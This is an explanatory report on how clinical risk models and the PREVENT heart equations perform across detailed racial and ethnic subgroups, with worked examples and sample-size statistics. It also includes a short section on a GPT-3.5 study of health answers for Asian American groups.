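Movva and colleagues found that outcome rates explained much more of the differences in performance. Across the 26 groups, the AUPRC and both error rates correlated with how often the outcome occurred (correlations between 0.56 and 0.88). Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, for whom model performance was often unusual, also had unusual outcome rates.

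The AUPRC depends directly on the outcome rate. A score that assigned risks at random would have an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, or about 0.45 for admission and 0.03 for return visits. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second have the outcome, 84% of flagged patients in the first group will have it, compared with only 67% in the second. The AUPRC will be lower in the second group even though the model's error rates are the same in both.

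A low AUPRC can therefore be hard to interpret. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which tested models that predict outcomes such as organ transplant failure, reported AUPRCs of 0.57 for women and 0.45 for Black patients as a possible disparity. A reader would need each group's outcome rate to know how much of the difference came from the model.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate usually change with the outcome rate when one group has more high-risk patients than another, though they don't have to. Suppose a model assigns each patient a risk of either 20% or 60% and flags those at 60%, and these predicted risks exactly match the actual outcome rates in both groups.

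| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Have the outcome | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 33% |
| Group B | 150 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 14% |

The model misses a quarter of the cases in group A and half of those in group B, although its risk estimate is correct for every patient. A larger share of group B's cases occurs among low-risk patients, whom the model does not flag. The AUROC also differs slightly (0.71 in group A and 0.68 in group B).

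This may partly explain the model's errors for Brazilian patients in Boston. The hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for them. Movva and colleagues say the model underestimated their risk, but a model that estimated it correctly could produce the same pattern, as in group B.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) found a similar result across broad categories in the same database, using a model that predicted admission without race (*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*).

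| | Admitted | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 65% | 17% | 75% |
| Asian | 31% | 58% | 10% | 80% |
| Other | 30% | 58% | 10% | 81% |
| Black | 29% | 54% | 11% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 49% | 10% | 80% |

Sensitivity was lower in groups with lower admission rates, though calibration was generally good in every group. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, was higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients, although the model missed half of the Hispanic patients who were admitted. When few patients have the outcome, a model can be accurate by rarely predicting it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a chest X-ray model had 89% accuracy but 10% sensitivity in a subgroup made up largely of men with a high body mass index.

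Licoppe and colleagues then added race as an input. The AUROC for all patients barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.839, but sensitivity fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. Some patients had visits in both the training and the test data, so the model may do somewhat worse on new patients.

### Differences in patients and in what their symptoms mean

In the Movva study, the AUROC also varied between detailed groups but was not correlated with their outcome rates, so Movva and colleagues looked at the groups' illnesses. Hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Heart failure linked to high blood pressure was about nine times as common among Russian patients as among other White patients. Black patients who gave a detailed group had fewer existing illnesses than those who gave only "Black", perhaps because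 more of them were immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States.

These comparisons of how common each diagnosis was did not adjust for age. If the Russian patients were older, for instance, that could account for some of their extra heart disease. But age would still affect how well a model performed for them.

The researchers also tested whether symptoms and illnesses raised risk equally in every detailed group. For each broad category, they fitted one regression that gave each detailed group its own average risk but assumed that each symptom or illness had the same effect in all of them. They fitted another that let these effects differ between groups. The second regression fitted significantly better in all four categories for admission and for death or intensive care, and in every category except Asian for return visits.

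For example, triage acuity (a nurse's score from 1 to 5 for how urgent a case is) was linked differently to death or intensive care across the detailed groups within three of the four broad categories. A score of 3 could therefore mean a higher risk for one group than for another, and a model that treats all 3s alike would be wrong for at least one of them. The data can't show whether nurses judged some patients less accurately or the groups differed in other ways.

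### When a gap is a fault in the model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which performance gaps between groups would remain with the best possible model, depending on how the groups differ. The table covers models that are not given the patient's group.

| How the groups differ | Example | Best possible model |
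|---|---|---|
| One group has more high-risk patients, but the same information means the same risk | More patients in one group arrive with severe symptoms | Calibrated in both groups, but sensitivity and false positive rates usually differ |
| The same information means a different risk | The same triage score precedes intensive care more often in one group | Usually miscalibrated in at least one group |
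| One group has more cases, but cases look the same in both groups, as do non-cases | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms | Equal sensitivity and false positive rates, but miscalibrated |

A model can be poorly calibrated even when its sensitivity is the same in every group. Sensitivity can also differ between groups without any fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of each group's risks would not generally make all measures equal across groups.

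Pfohl and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison after matching the groups on something that might explain the gap. In the example with two risk levels, an analyst could give more weight to group A's low-risk patients, so that they made up three-quarters of the group, as in group B. Group A's sensitivity would then fall to 50%, the same as group B's. If a gap remained, the analyst would have reason to suspect that the same information meant different things in the two groups. Pfohl and colleagues' own version compares each group with the whole population, weighted to resemble that group.

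The method can also make a bad model look acceptable. A model that ignores most of the useful information may perform equally badly for similar patients in every group, and matching would remove its gaps too. Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on census data about income and health insurance, so it still needs testing on clinical models.

By this reasoning, some of the gaps in Boston were probably faults, because the same information meant different things in different detailed groups and better models were therefore possible. Movva and colleagues also found that in 8 of 12 combinations of broad category and outcome, at least one detailed group's calibration error differed significantly from its category's. However, their measure averages the size of the errors regardless of direction, so chance errors don't cancel out. The Korean group had only 774 visits, so its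 admission predictions could show an average error of several percentage points even if every prediction was right.

The simplest correction would be to raise or lower each detailed group's predictions by a fixed amount. This could fix the group's average predicted risk, but Movva and colleagues point out that it would not change the group's AUROC or AUPRC.

All these tests assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Admission is a decision, and Licoppe and colleagues could not tell whether the doctor or the patient had made it. If a hospital turned away Hispanic patients whom it should have admitted, a model could be perfectly calibrated to the hospital's decisions and still underestimate those patients' need for care.

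Unequal care can even make a model look better for the group that receives less of it. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts opioid use and had an AUROC of 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients. The researchers link the higher figure to "upstream bias", which arises before the data reach the model. For example, if doctors diagnosed only the most obvious cases of a condition in one group, those cases would be easy to rank above healthy patients, and the missed cases would be counted as healthy.

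### How far the Boston result can be trusted

The finding that variation was larger within categories in 9 of 12 comparisons is somewhat uncertain, because results for small groups vary more by chance, which makes detailed groups seem more different from each other than they are. To account for this, Movva and colleagues repeated the calculation after shrinking each broad category to about 15% of its size, so that the broad categories and the detailed groups had the same average size. Variation was still larger within categories in the same nine comparisons.

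But the detailed groups average about 15,000 visits each mainly because one of them, White patients with only a broad label, has 225,000. Half of the 26 groups have fewer than 2,000. After shrinking, the smallest broad category still had about 2,800 visits, which is larger than 14 of the detailed groups, so the control removed only part of the extra chance variation. The remaining variation matters most for rare outcomes. At the overall rate of 3%, only about 23 of the 774 Korean visits would have led to a return visit, so a few patients could change the false negative rate by 10 percentage points or more.

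The 34 significant differences are stronger evidence because the significance tests allowed for the uncertainty in each group's result. They show that broad categories hid real differences at this hospital, even if the typical size of those differences is uncertain.

The result also depends on which groups are placed in each category. Most labels in the database already included a broad category, and Brazilians came under "White", in line with US census practice, though many people would class them as Latino. Because Brazilian patients often had unusual results, moving them out of the White category would probably reduce the variation within it. Movva and colleagues accept that the assignment is debatable but argue that any assignment would hide differences.

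Whichever category Brazilians belong in, a model's results for White patients show almost nothing about how well it works for Brazilians, because they account for only 0.6% of that category's visits. Even if the model missed every Brazilian patient who needed admission, its sensitivity for White patients would fall by less than one percentage point.

Nearly half of the Asian patients gave only that broad label, and some of them were presumably Chinese or Indian. The "Chinese" results therefore cover only the patients who chose "Chinese", and these patients may differ from other Chinese patients. Movva and colleagues found no clear link between having a detailed label and the year of the visit, insurance, means of arrival or where the patient went afterwards. But other differences, such as how long patients had lived in the United States, could matter.

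Some of the detailed groups are still broad. Mrs Pham, the invented Vietnamese patient, would be "Southeast Asian" in this database, as would a Filipino or Cambodian patient.

The hospital also records race separately at each admission, so a patient's entries can differ. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), which described the race and ethnicity of 4,579 heart-scan patients from the same hospital, used each patient's most frequent entry. Only one of these patients had reported more than one race or ethnicity, so the race field is almost useless for studying multiracial patients.

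Finally, the study covers one hospital, in Boston. The city has large Cape Verdean, Brazilian and Portuguese communities, and results for them may not apply elsewhere. Movva and colleagues caution against generalising about particular groups, and suggest that a study of several hospitals might find larger differences than they did.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole analysis elsewhere. Fairness researchers often cite its conclusion without testing it on new patients, as *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) does. Others have used the same hospital's data but with broad categories. *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024) adapted the Movva study's code and compared four broad groups. Licoppe and colleagues found 33 different entries in the race field and reduced them to five by keeping the first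 word of each, so a Cape Verdean patient became "Black". This rule would probably have put "Portuguese" and "South American" patients in "Other", because those labels did not begin with a broad category.

The closest thing to a replication is in heart disease research, where *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) and *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) both found that the PREVENT equations performed differently across Asian subgroups.

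## What changes when Asian, Pacific Islander and Hispanic patients are separated?

Two large studies in California tested the PREVENT heart risk equations on detailed racial and ethnic groups. Both found that the equations tend to overestimate risk for Asian patients, in some groups much more than in others, and one found that they underestimate it for Pacific Islanders. Dividing Hispanic patients into subgroups changed little, though the only sizable subgroup was Mexican. The two studies' results differ for Filipino patients, perhaps because the studies measured observed risk differently.

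### Health differences within the "Asian" category

Gordon and colleagues compared how common several conditions were in each group of Kaiser Permanente members in Northern California. They adjusted the rates to what they would be if every group had the same mix of ages and sexes.

| | Diabetes | High blood pressure | Coronary artery disease, ages 65–84 | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 23.1% | 42.8% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
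| Chinese | 15.6% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 18.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Japanese | 18.1% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 18.7% | 35.7% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| South Asian | 29.1% | 43.4% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Filipino | 31.9% | 56.1% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Pacific Islander | 34.5% | 53.1% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| White | 12.8% | 37.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% |

The "All Asian" row, which leaves out Pacific Islanders, poorly represents the individual Asian groups. No Asian group in the table had a diabetes rate within four percentage points of the 23.1% average. Coronary artery disease was slightly less common in Asian patients as a whole than in White patients, but much more common in South Asian patients, who smoked the least. Some of the individual groups' rates also average very different numbers. Among Southeast Asians, 13.8% of men smoked, compared with 1.3% of women.

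These differences alone don't make a risk model wrong. A model that includes diabetes and blood pressure will correctly give Filipino patients higher predictions on average.

### How the PREVENT equations work

The American Heart Association introduced PREVENT in 2023 for adults who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, describe how the equations behave. The base version uses:

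- age and sex
- total and HDL ("good") cholesterol
- systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings)
- eGFR, the kidney measure
- whether the patient has diabetes, smokes, or takes blood pressure drugs or statins

A fuller version can add a long-term blood sugar test (haemoglobin A1c), a urine test for kidney damage, and a deprivation score for the patient's neighbourhood.

The equations estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, the risk of heart failure, and the total risk of any of these. They give a 10-year risk for people aged 30 to 79 and a 30-year risk for those aged 30 to 59. For a man with average measurements, the total 10-year risk rises from 0.7% at age 30 to 22.8% at age 79. For a woman with average measurements, it rises from 0.3% to 17.4%.

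PREVENT does not use race as an input, unlike the older Pooled Cohort Equations, which researchers developed using only Black and White adults. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* attributes the removal of race to a scientific consensus that racial differences in cardiovascular risk have social rather than biological causes. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) also cites health equity. PREVENT therefore gives a Chinese man and a Filipino man with identical measurements the same predicted risk, even if their groups' risks differ for reasons that the inputs don't capture.

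In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) built the equations from 25 data sets covering 3,281,919 people. Of these people, 3% were Asian, 5% Hispanic and 13% Black, according to the review *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. Prediction errors for Asian patients therefore had little influence on the equations, and errors for Korean or Vietnamese patients had even less.

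### Sutter Health: 361,778 patients

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (the Sutter study) used the records of primary care patients at Sutter Health in Northern California from 2010 to 2023. The researchers predicted each patient's risk from measurements taken over two years, then looked for a first diagnosis of cardiovascular disease over an average of 8.1 years. These are the results for total cardiovascular risk, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

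| | Patients | Had an event | C statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 81,424 | 3.2% | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 2.3% | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 3.0% | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 4.6% | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) |
| Japanese | 4,174 | 5.6% | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 0.85 (0.76–0.94) |
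| Korean | 2,369 | 3.0% | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | 0.79 (0.64–0.93) |
| Vietnamese | 2,369 | 2.9% | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |
| Other Asian | 11,478 | 3.3% | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |
| All Hispanic | 40,897 | 5.5% | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 5.5% | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) | 1.01 (0.92–1.10) |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 5.1% | 0.82 (0.76–0.88) | 0.95 (0.54–1.36) |
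| Other Hispanic | 20,508 | 5.5% | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) |
| Black | 12,134 | 9.0% | 0.77 (0.76–0.79) | 1.16 (1.09–1.23) |
| White | 193,337 | 7.9% | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 1.18 (1.11–1.25) |
| Unknown race | 22,386 | 2.7% | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) | 0.71 (0.66–0.75) |

A slope below 1 generally means that the equations overestimate risk. The slope was 0.84 for all Asian patients, but in the two largest groups it was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients, with confidence intervals that are far apart. The C statistics don't reflect this difference. The equations ranked Chinese patients by risk more accurately than they ranked White patients, even though they overestimated Chinese patients' risk.

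Predictions for Asian Indian patients were at least 23% too high on average, even though their slope of 0.99 was close to the ideal of 1. The ratio of average predicted risk to observed risk ranged from 1.23 for Japanese patients to 1.54 for Chinese patients, with every other Asian group in between. The slope can be near 1 when all the predictions are too high by a similar amount. For example, if a model predicts risks of 2%, 4% and 6% for three equal groups whose true risks are 1%, 3% and 5%, the slope is exactly 1, but the average prediction is a third too high.

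The worst-calibrated group also depends on the outcome. For heart attack and stroke, the slope was lowest for Filipino patients (0.71) and close to 1 for Vietnamese patients (0.96). For heart failure, it was 0.81 for Filipino patients and only 0.67 for Vietnamese patients.

The three Hispanic groups had similar results, but this is weak evidence that Hispanic patients can safely be treated as one group. Half of the Hispanic patients were in "Other Hispanic", which combined populations too small to analyse separately. The interval for Puerto Rican patients is so wide that the equations could be badly wrong for them in either direction.

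The equations predicted risk well for Mexican patients but overestimated it for Filipino patients, although the two groups were similar in age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and diabetes. The researchers infer that something outside the equations affects risk. Treatment could be one such factor, since 46% of Filipino patients had a prescription for blood pressure drugs, compared with 35% of Mexican patients.

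Patients of unknown race had the lowest slope in the table, 0.71. Many studies merge such patients with "Other", but Sutter kept them separate, and its "Other" group had a slope of 1.14. That group combined Pacific Islanders, American Indians, multiracial patients and people who had chosen "other", so the study has no separate result for Pacific Islanders.

### Kaiser Permanente: 542,848 adults

*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (the Kaiser study) followed people who were members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California on September 30, 2009, for up to ten years. It included 110,855 Asian, 7,716 Pacific Islander and 424,277 White adults, but no Black or Hispanic adults.

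The researchers measured calibration as predicted risk divided by observed risk, so **a ratio above 1 means overestimation**, the opposite of what a value above 1 means for Sutter's slope. The table gives the age- and sex-adjusted rate of new cardiovascular disease cases per 1,000 people per year and the calibration ratios for total cardiovascular risk.

| | Adults | New cases | Ratio, base equation | Ratio, full equation |
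|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 5.22 | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 5.97 | 0.86 (0.76–0.95) | 0.74 (0.66–0.82) |
| All Asian | 110,855 | 3.73 | 1.18 (1.14–1.21) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 2.60 | 1.29 (1.19–1.40) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 4.09 | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 0.91 (0.88–0.96) |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 3.06 | 1.23 (1.12–1.37) | 0.98 (0.89–1.09) |
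| Korean | 5,843 | 2.55 | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.07 (0.96–1.20) |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 3.47 | 1.08 (0.97–1.18) | 0.84 (0.76–0.93) |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 2.79 | 1.23 (1.08–1.38) | 0.97 (0.85–1.09) |
| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 3.44 | 1.04 (0.91–1.19) | 0.83 (0.72–0.95) |

Pacific Islanders had the highest rate of new disease and Koreans the lowest, at less than half the Pacific Islander rate. The base equation overestimated risk for Asian adults (a ratio of 1.18) and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders (0.86), but the 1977 federal standard put both groups in one category. Weighting the two ratios by the number of events gives about 1.15 for that combined category, because the Asian group is much larger. An analyst who saw only the combined ratio might lower everyone's predictions by 13%, which would worsen the underestimate for Pacific Islanders by reducing their ratio from 0.86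 to about 0.75.

The full equation underestimated risk by 16% for South Asian adults and 9% for Filipino adults, but was about right for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese adults. The ratio for Asian adults as a whole was 0.96, so a clinic that checked only the broad category would probably conclude that the equation was suitable for all its Asian patients.

It is unclear why the full equation improved predictions for some groups but worsened them for Pacific Islander and White adults. In the study's table, blood sugar results were missing for 70.3% of Asian adults and 76.5% of White adults, and urine results for 78.0% and 81.9%, although the researchers suggest that both were missing more often for Asian adults. Because so many results were missing, the study provides little evidence of how the full equation performs when a patient has had all the tests.

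The C statistics again varied less than the calibration did. With the base equation, they ranged from 0.738 for Vietnamese adults to 0.806 for Chinese adults, compared with 0.764 for White adults. Only the C statistic for Chinese adults differed clearly from that for White adults.

Of the Asian adults, 24.3% gave no detailed group. The ratios for the seven detailed groups, weighted by size, average about 1.15, slightly below the 1.18 for all Asian adults. The equations therefore probably overestimated risk somewhat more for people who gave no detailed group, so results for "Chinese" or "Filipino" adults may not apply to everyone of that origin.

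### Where the two studies agree and disagree

| | Sutter slope (below 1: overestimates) | Kaiser base ratio (above 1: overestimates) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73 | 1.29 | Both show clear overestimation |
| Korean | 0.79 | 1.39 | Both show clear overestimation |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 1.23 | Both show overestimation |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 | 1.23 | Both show overestimation |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 1.06 | Large error at Sutter, small at Kaiser |
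| Asian Indian; South Asian | 0.99 | 1.08 | Similar here, but Sutter's own ratio was at least 1.23 |
| White | 1.18 | 0.84 | Both show underestimation |
| Pacific Islander | Not separate | 0.86 | Only Kaiser has a result |

The slope and the ratio measure different things, so a slope of 0.77 can't be converted into a ratio. Sutter's own ratios, which allow a fairer comparison, were generally higher than Kaiser's. For Filipino patients, the ratio was at least 1.23 at Sutter and 1.06 at Kaiser.

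The different definitions of an event don't explain this. Sutter counted diagnoses from any setting, including a doctor's office, while Kaiser counted only hospital diagnoses and deaths. Sutter's broader definition should have included more events, which would raise the observed risk and make overestimation look smaller.

Shorter follow-up is a better explanation. PREVENT predicts ten-year risk, but Sutter followed patients for only 8.1 years on average. Kaiser used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for patients who leave early. Sutter's observed risks match the share of patients who had an event, without that adjustment. Among Hispanic patients, for example, the observed risk was 5.5%, and 2,249 of 40,897 (5.5%) had an event. Comparing ten years of predicted risk with about eight years of events makes a model appear to overestimate risk.

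A rough correction is to multiply Sutter's ratio by the share of the ten years that patients were followed. Chinese patients were followed for an average of 8.4 years, so their ratio would fall from 1.54 to 1.29, the same as Kaiser's. Filipino patients were followed for 8.0 years, so their lowest possible ratio would fall from 1.23 to 0.98, and the corrected ratio could be as low as Kaiser's 1.06. The correction works less well for Japanese patients, whose ratio would fall to 1.09, below Kaiser's 1.23. It is imprecise because risk rises with age, but it suggests that some of Sutter's overestimation came from the method. Patients of unknown race had the shortest follow-up of any group, at 6.6 years. Dividing their slope by the share of the ten years they were followed would raise it from 0.71 to about 1.08, so the equations may not overestimate their risk at all.

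Missing data could also contribute. Sutter excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise suitable patients (45%) because at least one key measurement was missing. Kaiser excluded people with missing cholesterol, blood pressure or kidney results. These people tended to be younger and were less often on treatment. Kaiser also counted everyone with no smoking record, about 30% of the cohort, as a non-smoker. If some of them smoked, their predicted risk was too low, which would hide part of any overestimation.

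Neither study adjusted for treatment that began after the first measurements, which makes both results harder to interpret. A patient who later starts a statin may avoid a heart attack that the equations correctly predicted. If doctors treated Filipino patients more intensively at Sutter than at Kaiser, the equations would seem to overestimate risk more at Sutter, even if the patients' untreated risk was the same.

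Finally, the two studies' groups differ. Kaiser's "South Asian" group includes Pakistani and Bangladeshi adults and had an average age of 50.6, while Sutter's "Asian Indian" patients averaged 42.8. Both studies covered people with access to care in California, and neither had separate results for groups such as Hmong or Burmese patients.

The overestimation in Chinese patients is the best-supported finding. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) also found it, using a long-running study of volunteers from six US cities. But only 25 of the 730 Chinese participants had a heart attack or stroke, and the test was not independent because the developers of PREVENT had used data from the same volunteers.

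### Two patients near a treatment threshold

A 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure uses a total 10-year risk of 7.5% as a threshold for starting medication. According to Krishnan and colleagues, a man with average measurements reaches that risk at age 63 and a woman at 68.

Suppose Mr Lau, who is Chinese, and Mr Fonoti, who is Samoan, both have mildly raised blood pressure. The base equation predicts a risk of 8% for Mr Lau and 7% for Mr Fonoti. Dividing each prediction by the Kaiser ratio for that man's group gives his corrected risk.

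| | Mr Lau | Mr Fonoti |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Kaiser ratio | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Corrected risk | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Corrected risk, using the ends of the ratio's interval | 5.7% to 6.7% | 7.4% to 9.2% |
| Above the threshold as predicted? | Yes | No |
| Above the threshold after correction? | No | Yes |

The equation ranks the two men's risks in the wrong order, and correcting it reverses both treatment decisions. Without the correction, Mr Lau might take a drug for years although his risk is below the 7.5% threshold, and Mr Fonoti might go without one that the guideline would support. The reversal is less certain for Mr Fonoti, because his corrected risk could be just under the threshold.

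Among Chinese patients, the correction would change the decision only for those with a predicted risk between 7.5% and about 9.7%, and among Pacific Islanders, only for those between about 6.5% and 7.5%. An otherwise average Chinese man would reach a true risk of 7.5% three or four years later than the equation predicts, and an otherwise average Pacific Islander man would reach it two or three years earlier.

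The thresholds for statins are different and use only the risk of heart attack and stroke. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the 2026 cholesterol guideline, which recommends treatment at a 10-year risk of 5% or more and considers it reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. Kaiser's base ratio for this outcome was 1.49 in Chinese adults. If Mr Lau's predicted risk were 6%, the guideline would recommend a statin. Dividing by 1.49 would correct his risk to about 4%, at which the guideline considers a statin reasonable after a discussion.

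These calculations assume that a group's average ratio applies to each person in it. It may not, because a model's error can differ between low-risk and high-risk patients, and because Mr Lau may differ from the average Chinese member of Kaiser.

The 2026 guideline adjusts for ancestry after the PREVENT estimate, when doctors consider "risk enhancers", which are factors the equations leave out. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) lists South Asian and Filipino ancestry among them, and the review *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?* notes that this is the first edition to name both.

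The two PREVENT studies only partly support this. Filipino and South Asian patients have more heart disease than most other Asian groups, but an enhancer should reflect risk beyond what the equation already predicts. In both studies, the base equation overestimated Filipino patients' risk of heart attack and stroke, so raising the estimate would increase the error. The case for the enhancers is stronger with the full equation, which underestimated both groups' total cardiovascular risk at Kaiser. The guideline also mentions "other ancestral groups" at higher risk. These could include Pacific Islanders, for whom the Kaiser results give a better reason to raise the estimate. A doctor or computer program can apply these enhancers only if the patient's record is more specific than "Asian".

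### Good overall performance or a need for tailored models?

The Sutter researchers concluded that PREVENT "accurately predicted" events across diverse Asian and Hispanic patients, with small differences between groups. The Kaiser researchers also found good overall performance, but concluded that tailored models were needed.

The two studies' conclusions differ more than their results because they tested different things. The Sutter study compared PREVENT with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk significantly in every group, and found PREVENT a clear improvement. The Kaiser study tested whether PREVENT worked equally well for every group and found that it did not. Sutter's comparison is the relevant one for a clinic choosing between the old equations and the new ones, but PREVENT may still misestimate Mr Fonoti's risk even if the old equations were worse.

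Despite its favourable conclusion, the Sutter study also suggests recalibrating the equations for different racial and ethnic groups. That would reintroduce race, which PREVENT's developers deliberately left out, and would require agreement on the size of each correction. Kaiser's results suggest lowering base predictions for Filipino patients by about 6%, while Sutter's uncorrected ratio implies lowering them by at least 19%. A correction for Chinese patients has more support, though its size also depends on the study and on which version of the equations a clinic uses.

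Another option, suggested by the Kaiser researchers, is to measure the social differences between groups directly. Median household income, for example, ranges from about $44,000 for Burmese Americans to $119,000 for Indian Americans. PREVENT's deprivation score describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals and has little effect on predicted risk. According to Krishnan and colleagues, the predicted risk for a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average measurements is 1.6% in the least deprived tenth of neighbourhoods and 2.0% in the most deprived. The Kaiser study cites earlier work in which adding information about individuals' circumstances improved calibration for Black and White participants. Nobody appears to have tested this in separate Asian subgroups.

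### A language model's answers about Asian American health

Language models can also produce answers that fit some Asian groups better than others. In *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (2025), Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which health issues should concern a member of a given group. They collected 1,000 answers for each of 21 Asian American groups and for "Asian American" in general, then ranked the conditions in each set by how often they appeared.

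The model's general "Asian American" ranking correlated most strongly with its Chinese and Taiwanese rankings (0.77 each), followed by its Japanese (0.74) and Korean (0.64) rankings. The correlation was only 0.44 for the Filipino ranking and 0.22 for the Indian one. Someone who asked about "Asian American" health would therefore have received advice closer to what the model gave for East Asian groups than to what it gave for Filipinos or Indians.

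Naming a detailed group helped, but not consistently. The model often mentioned trauma for Cambodian and Hmong people, many of whom came to the United States as refugees, and gallbladder disease for Indian people. On average, 63% of the conditions listed for a group also appeared in the general list. Some overlap is appropriate because heart disease and diabetes are common in every group. The omissions are more informative. The answers left out stomach cancer for Korean and Japanese people and cervical cancer for Hmong women.

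The study tested one model, now several generations old, and newer models may do better. It also did not test medical decisions about real patients. But a general answer can miss large differences within a group. In California, the cervical cancer rate was 36.6 per 100,000 among Hmong women, compared with 11.8 among Asian and Pacific Islander women as a whole and 8.0 among White women. A Hmong woman who relied on the model's list would not have learned that screening for this cancer was especially important for her.

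## Can results for small groups be trusted?

The reliability of a small group's result depends mainly on how many of its patients had the outcome. With 50 such patients, a model's measured sensitivity can easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, and chance alone can make ten groups look unequal even when the model works equally well for all of them. Statistical methods can reduce the uncertainty by using information from other patients, but their assumptions may be wrong for the group being studied.

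### Why the number of cases matters

In the Sutter Health study of heart risk, the result for Puerto Rican patients was very uncertain because only about 44 of them had a cardiovascular event. Sensitivity is also uncertain when few patients in a group have the outcome, because it is calculated only from those patients. The false positive rate is usually less affected, because it is calculated from patients without the outcome, and most patients don't have it.

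For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval extends in each direction by about:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If many hospitals ran the same test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The table shows the margin for a sensitivity of 80%, and how many patients a hospital needs if 5% of them have the outcome.

| Cases | Margin, in percentage points | Patients needed |
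|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 | 1,000 |
| 200 | ±5.5 | 4,000 |
| 500 | ±3.5 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | 40,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts death in hospital, using a database of 212,140 patients. Only about 163 of the 8,189 Black patients (2%) died, while about 2,240 White patients did. The 95% interval for the AUROC was roughly three times as wide for Black patients (0.77 to 0.87) as for White patients (0.79 to 0.82).

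Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. (Statisticians call this chance the test's power.) The number of cases needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

With 50 cases in each group, the power is only about 21%, so a hospital would usually find no significant difference even though the model misses 50% more cases in the second group. A very large comparison group helps, but the smaller group still needs about 165 cases.

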